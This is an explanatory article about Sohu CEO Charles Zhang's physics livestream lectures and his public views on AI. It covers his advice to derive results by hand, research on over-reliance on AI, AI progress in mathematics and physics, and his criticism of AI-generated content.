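He recommends spending one third of study time reading and two thirds thinking and deriving. For the exam students, he split the two thirds equally (China Science Daily). They should put down the pen and picture what is physically happening when thinking, and work through the equations by hand when deriving. He calls this the "Feynman method", though people generally use that name for explaining a subject in plain words to find gaps in understanding. Zhang does that too, since he regards talking as part of thinking and tells students to talk and write a lot.

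He also believes that amateurs have an advantage, because they have no exams to pass, no papers to publish and no fear of being called stupid. He compares himself to someone let loose in a china shop who often finds a path through. At the anniversary event, three regular participants, whom the programme calls class representatives, recalled some of his approaches. To calculate how a particle tunnels through a barrier, Zhang divided the barrier into thin blocks. The particle's wave shrinks by an easily calculated factor in each block, and multiplying the factors gives an estimate of how much gets through. He also explained how gravity bends light by treating the space around a star as glass whose refractive index rises towards the star.

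These are good ways to understand the physics, but physicists already knew them, along with the coefficient matching in the Legendre lecture. Zhang has learned a great deal of physics with this method, but so far it has not led to any new physics.

A teacher who came to a subject late and has just struggled with it remembers what was confusing, but may miss difficulties in harmless-looking steps that an experienced lecturer would recognize. Writing out every line at least lets a knowledgeable viewer spot the resulting mistakes.

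Zhang gives three reasons for going back to physics. He regrets having left the field, the lectures help Sohu's livestreaming and social network, and he wants to show young people that physics is interesting and that they can learn it by talking about it with others.

### How much do viewers learn?

Zhang guesses that "99% of people may not understand" the physics class, but that the few who share his interest think it is very good. He has also said that even physics students may not follow general relativity the first time, though they can rewatch the recording. If the average audience really is about 18,000, the remaining 1 percent would be 180 people, enough to fill a large university lecture hall but far from mass education.

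There is little independent evidence, and physicists have taken part in the programme mostly as guests. Market Watcher's *Zhang Chaoyang to Host Physics Dialogues with Anthony Zee and David Tong* announced conversations with two prominent theorists, and several physics professors attended the 2026 exam session. Chen Zheng, a physics professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said at Sohu's anniversary event that comparing gravitational with electric potential can help students understand electric fields. This is a fair point about teaching, but Chen was speaking at the company's own event and also publishes on the follow feed. Neither Chen's comment nor the guest appearances are reviews of the lectures or books.

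There are no prominent reports of errors either, but this is only weak evidence of accuracy, because few people qualified to check 30,000 minutes of lectures have any reason to do so. No one seems to have tested viewers' knowledge before and after watching, so it is unknown whether many people learn physics from the lectures. The case for the class therefore rests on the content of individual lectures, and the examples above are sound physics.

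### Teaching and running Sohu

Zhang is open about the physics class's commercial purpose, calling it "brand communication". He says that both classes help the follow feed attract users, although the feed's success does not depend on the classes. According to KrASIA, the physics class began as part of a wider move by Sohu Video towards educational livestreams, which already included experts on culture, cars and law. Other science presenters have since joined the follow feed and can copy the class's format of a live lecture, questions from viewers, a recording and then short clips.

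In August 2026, Zhang responded to suggestions that he had abandoned the business for physics, saying that the classes are only part of his work and that he spends more of his time on products and management. His own account of his routine makes this plausible, but it also shows that teaching takes up around two ordinary working days a week. The English class has averaged nearly four sessions a week, which takes about six hours including preparation, and he spends another day preparing physics, plus the time for the lecture itself.

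Some of that time counts as work for Sohu. Zhang argues in CGTN's *From MIT to chalkboard* that a true chief executive has to be a hands-on product manager and a heavy user of the product, and a presenter who streams several times a week will notice when the software fails. A day spent on tensors is harder to justify this way. Still, the lectures cannot have caused Sohu to fall behind, because it had lost out in microblogs and on mobile phones years before they began. A fairer criticism is that Sohu, with its shrinking revenue, might need those two days more than its viewers do.

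## What he says about AI

Zhang has given most of his views on AI in comments to reporters after his lectures, in livestreamed conversations with scientists, and at the annual World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He has never worked in AI research, but he trained as a physicist and heads a media company that decided against building a large language model. His answers are usually short, and he gives no reasons for some of his conclusions.

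In 2023, as other Chinese technology companies rushed to respond to ChatGPT, Zhang warned against blindly following trends. In *China's Big Tech bosses take different business approaches towards generative AI*, Deng and Jiang group him with Pony Ma of Tencent as cautious, in contrast to the heads of Baidu and Alibaba. Ma was cautious only about timing, since Tencent was already working on its own model.

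Zhang does not appear to have said at that point whether he thought a machine could think. His closest statement since then came in Wuzhen in November 2025, when he said that the brain and AI process information in fundamentally different ways, according to TMTPost's *Sohu's Charles Zhang Urges Rationality in the AI Era*. That doesn't answer the question, because two very different processes could both count as thinking.

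### "Calculate it yourself"

Zhang's most frequent advice about AI is to keep doing the work by hand. If people hand everything over to AI, he said in Wuzhen, "we will lose the ability to create knowledge" (Fan (2025), in *Zhang Chaoyang emphasized active thinking in AI era*). Punning on *zhishi fenzi*, the Chinese term for an intellectual (roughly a "person of knowledge"), he says AI turns everybody into a *zhidao fenzi*, a person who merely knows things. (*Fenzi* can also mean "molecule", so TMTPost's English version says "knowing molecule".) He thinks humanity as a whole will become smarter because everyone can look up the background to anything. But he doesn't count that as understanding, which he says requires following a human path of thought.

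Zhang gave the example of a Sun-synchronous satellite after his September 2026 lecture at Beijing Normal University. He told Caijing that an AI can state the orbit immediately, but people who have not done the calculation still won't understand the precession behind it or how the Earth's flattened shape produces a torque.

Earth-observation satellites often use these orbits because they pass over each place at about the same local time every day, so the shadows in their pictures are comparable. To follow the Sun, the orbital plane has to turn eastward by 360° in 365.24 days, or 0.986° a day.

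The orbital plane turns because the Earth bulges, with a radius about 21 km larger at the equator than at the poles. The bulge pulls a satellite slightly towards the equatorial plane, southward when it is in the north and northward when it is in the south. These pulls create a torque that acts to tip the orbit into that plane. The orbit responds like a leaning, spinning top. Its angular momentum points at right angles to the orbital plane, and the torque shifts that direction sideways, so it circles slowly around the Earth's axis and the plane turns with it.

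For a circular orbit of radius r, tilted at an angle i to the equator, the torque on each kilogram of satellite, averaged over one lap, has the size

τ = (3/2) J₂ (GMR²/r³) sin i cos i

where R is the Earth's radius at the equator and J₂, about 0.00108, measures how flattened the Earth is. The angular momentum of each kilogram is L = √(GMr), and only its sideways part, L sin i, has to turn. Dividing the torque by L sin i gives the rate at which the plane turns, counting eastward as positive:

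rate = −(3/2) J₂ n (R/r)² cos i

Here n is the satellite's angular speed, √(GM/r³). At an altitude of 800 km, r is 7,178 km and the satellite completes an orbit in about 101 minutes, so n is about 5,139° a day. The rate is −6.59° × cos i per day. Setting this equal to +0.986° gives cos i = −0.150, so i is about 98.6°. An angle above 90° means the satellite travels slightly against the Earth's rotation.

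The formula also contains information that the answer "98.6°" does not. An orbit directly over the poles never turns, because cos 90° is zero. The effect weakens quickly with height, so above roughly 6,000 km no circular orbit can be Sun-synchronous at any tilt.

This is a good example, but a language model can write out the same derivation, including the limit. Zhang acknowledged in 2025 that AI can recite and derive formulas flawlessly. His argument therefore assumes that people understand a result only by working through it, and that they need this understanding to produce anything new.

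### Does relying on AI weaken thinking?

Zhang has reportedly cited research from the MIT Media Lab to support his views on AI. The report comes from a short summary in Daily News, *Sohu CEO Charles Zhang Warns AI Cannot Replace Authentic Human Interaction*, which does not name the study. The most likely candidate is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues at the lab.

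They had 54 people write essays while an EEG recorded their brains' electrical activity. Some used ChatGPT, some used a search engine and some had no help. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on AI use, the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain areas involved in memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling them. They remained less engaged when they later wrote without the tool, but only 18 people took part in that last session, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026).

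That last session matters most for Zhang's claim, but it had only 18 participants. The other results are less alarming than they sound, because a brain that does less work during an easier task has not necessarily lost anything, and people naturally remember less of a text they did not write. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also argued for a more conservative interpretation in a formal comment on the preprint. And the participants wrote essays, which is quite different from deriving an orbit.

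Zhang may instead have meant another MIT experiment, reported in the Chinese news about six weeks before his August 2026 interviews. For four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines and pictures were genuine. With an AI assistant, their accuracy rose by 21 percent on average, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new pictures was 15.3 percent lower than at the start (快科技's *新研究：过度依赖AI削弱批判性思维 识假能力降15%* (2026)). This experiment is closer to his claim because it measures what people can do once the help is gone. However, 快科技 mentions no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, and without one, the drop could also come from boredom or harder pictures.

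The best evidence for his view comes from research on ordinary studying. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI can do for them and did worse on those topics in later supervised tests. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri et al., 2026) suggests that students who delegate more to AI could become less able to work alone and then need to delegate even more. In its survey, senior students were not reliably more careful than beginners.

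All of this concerns people who let AI do the work for them. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a mathematical model of the problem, treats AI as a substitute for thinking only when it takes over steps of the reasoning, so a student who derives the orbit and then asks an AI to find the mistake hasn't handed over any of the reasoning. Zhang's rule allows for this. In August 2026 he said that after getting an answer from AI, people should spend an equal amount of time thinking for themselves, or their brains will degenerate (Huanqiu's *人工智能会取代人类吗？* (2026)). No study seems to support the exact ratio, but the advice is sensible.

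One of his own guests, Xiao-Gang Wen, raised a harder objection in a three-hour conversation on 25 August 2026. Wen is an MIT physicist with an outstanding research record, known for the concept of topological order. China Entrepreneur's *张朝阳对话文小刚* (2026) reported him saying that he never derives anything. He guesses, checks, and guesses again, and AI helps by doing the integrals that used to stop him. He hands over much of the calculation and believes that he creates knowledge faster as a result.

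Wen can probably do this because his guesses draw on decades of physics. A beginner who skips the integrals has no such knowledge to draw on. Zhang's advice is therefore much stronger for learning physics than for doing research, and most of his viewers are presumably learners.

### The ultimate problems of physics

On 17 November 2026, Guangming Online published a video interview in which Zhang said that AI can punch and kick its way through mathematics but may run into obstacles in physics. He said AI makes research much more efficient but still cannot solve the ultimate problems of physics. The accompanying article does not include reasons for this view or list the problems he had in mind. The usual example of such a problem is quantum gravity, a theory that would combine general relativity with quantum mechanics.

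His conversations that August suggest possible reasons. The physicist Andrea Liu, his guest on 12 August, said that AI is very good at giving answers, though not always correct ones. She said the most important thing in physics, however, is to ask questions, the newer and more unusual the better. She added that language models differ from brains in their data, how they learn and their physical basis, so she expects AI to do many things that people don't do, without simply replacing them.

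Wen made a similar point about concepts, saying that research in physics often begins before there are words or mathematics for the subject. Once somebody has found the right definitions, Wen said, the physics is finished and AI can perhaps do the remaining logic, but AI cannot come up with such definitions, "at least not yet". Zhang answered that AI is like a horse and the human is the rider who points the way.

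The results in mathematics make this division of labour look less secure. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize, and in October it published hundreds of further results. In November, days after Zhang's interview appeared, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. A computer has checked every line of the proof, which is about 17 million lines of code. It is hard to believe that problems like these needed only faster calculation. The mathematician may have supplied the decisive ideas for the Riemann hypothesis, which would fit Zhang's comparison of the human to a rider, but that explanation is hard to apply to hundreds of results published in a month.

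Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bangalore, and a colleague collected 50 problems from physicists who had worked out the answers but never published them, so that no model could have seen them in training. A leading specialist would need about a day for each. Steed (2026) reports in *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？*, an article for the science outlet Guokr, that the best models solved about 60 percent of the problems in September. OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra then solved nearly 90 percent. When the organisers gave it the human solutions so that it could find its mistakes, it correctly identified errors in several of those solutions. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than three dollars a problem.

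But physicists wrote all 50 questions, and each had a definite answer. The test therefore does not contradict Liu or Wen, and AI has still not made a major discovery that physicists generally recognise. The closest is a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the nuclear forces. It has passed review, but physicists see it mainly as confirming what they already assumed (Guokr).

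The best reason to expect trouble in physics, which Zhang does not give in the article, is that a computer can check a proof, but only experiments or observations can confirm a theory of gravity. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at energies around 10¹⁵ times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. Some researchers have already used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new approach to quantum gravity, and no experiment or machine can currently show whether it is correct.

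People face the same obstacle, however. If an AI wrote down the right theory tomorrow, it might take decades for anyone to know it was right, but the AI would still have found it. Zhang is right that AI has not solved the ultimate problems of physics, but his claim is overconfident as a forecast. Wen's "not yet" is easier to defend. Guokr puts physics only about six to twelve months behind mathematics.

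The same article partly supports his other argument. Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students for now, and physicists worry that young people will no longer do the calculations that used to train their intuition.

### Tomatoes and carrots

Zhang objects to AI-made content mainly because no living person is behind it. He told Yicai in August 2026 that people read the news out of curiosity about how another living person sees the world, even though they think they read it to be well informed. They have troubles of their own and look for somebody to compare themselves with. In his view, a large language model can supply information but cannot satisfy that curiosity, because it has no life on which to base a view. He compares AI content to tomatoes forced with fertiliser, which look fine but taste of nothing, and human work to a carrot with some mud on it.

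Zhang told TMTPost that AI mostly replaces work that follows rules, such as programming, where he had seen many people lose their jobs in the first half of 2026. But he said Hollywood will keep making great films and human writers will still win the Nobel Prize in Literature.

The tomato comparison has two problems. First, Zhang says he never watches AI-generated content (21st Century Business Herald), so he is judging its quality without having seen it. Second, he used the comparison at the same press event to answer a writer who had told him that AI produced a fuller and deeper version of the writer's own articles, and that the job now felt worthless. If a professional writer finds the AI version better, the difference between human and AI work cannot be as obvious as Zhang suggests.

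Zhang wants digital presenters to be clearly labeled, because viewers who mistake one for a real person have wasted their time. Viewers would not need a label if they could tell the difference themselves, so on this view they want to know that a person is there. *PAUSE* describes a 2023 experiment that fits this view well. AI help made e-mail replies more polished and more positive, but recipients who suspected that AI was involved trusted the sender less.

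The argument is strongest for content in which the author matters, such as a memoir, a column or a livestream by someone the viewer has followed for years. It is much weaker for weather reports and summaries of court rulings, where most readers only want the facts, and much of what a news portal publishes is of this kind.

Sohu sells human-made content, and Zhang describes the company as a supplier of training text for large models. He joked to Wen that a Chinese model's answer about physics may well come from his own lectures. He would therefore benefit if readers and AI companies came to value human work more. This is a good reason to look for evidence beyond his word, but it doesn't make him wrong. The e-mail experiment would have had the same result whoever owned Sohu. He may also have built a social network around real people because he already believed in them.

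Zhang uses AI to look things up, and Sohu has released its own AI assistants. At an event on 6 December 2026, he said that users of the follow feed may post AI-generated pictures and video as long as a real person is behind the account, according to IT Home (IT之家, 2026). This position is more defensible than the one about tomatoes because it no longer depends on AI content being bad.

### Investment, lawsuits and safety

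At the same event, Zhang said that large models had greatly improved research in mathematics and physics, but that computing power, energy and data centres are expensive and it will take time to prove the commercial return. In November he had compared the boom to a gold rush, in which some people dig, others sell them shovels, food and water, and the diggers are not necessarily the ones who get rich. It is reasonable to separate the value of the technology from the profits of those who fund it. Railways and the early internet were both very useful but ruined many of their investors, and Zhang saw this happen with the internet as the founder of Sohu.

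His remarks on the dangers of AI are mostly about people misusing it. In Wuzhen in 2025 he named defamation, extortion and the loss of privacy. He said faked pictures and recordings have become so cheap to make that society could become "a fake world" where checking the truth is exhausting. He expects the courts to deal with this case by case, and pointed to the copyright disputes between media companies and search engines in the early 2000s. In his account, those lawsuits produced the "safe harbour" principle, under which a platform is generally not liable for what its users post if it removes unlawful material once it learns of it.

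The history is a little different, because the United States put the safe harbour into a statute in 1998 and China put it into a regulation in 2006, and courts then worked out the details. Legislators have moved first on AI too. Chinese rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, two months before he spoke. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and a victim of an anonymous fake may have nobody to sue.

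In these interviews, Zhang gives no view on whether people could lose control of AI systems or how governments should regulate the companies that build the most powerful ones.
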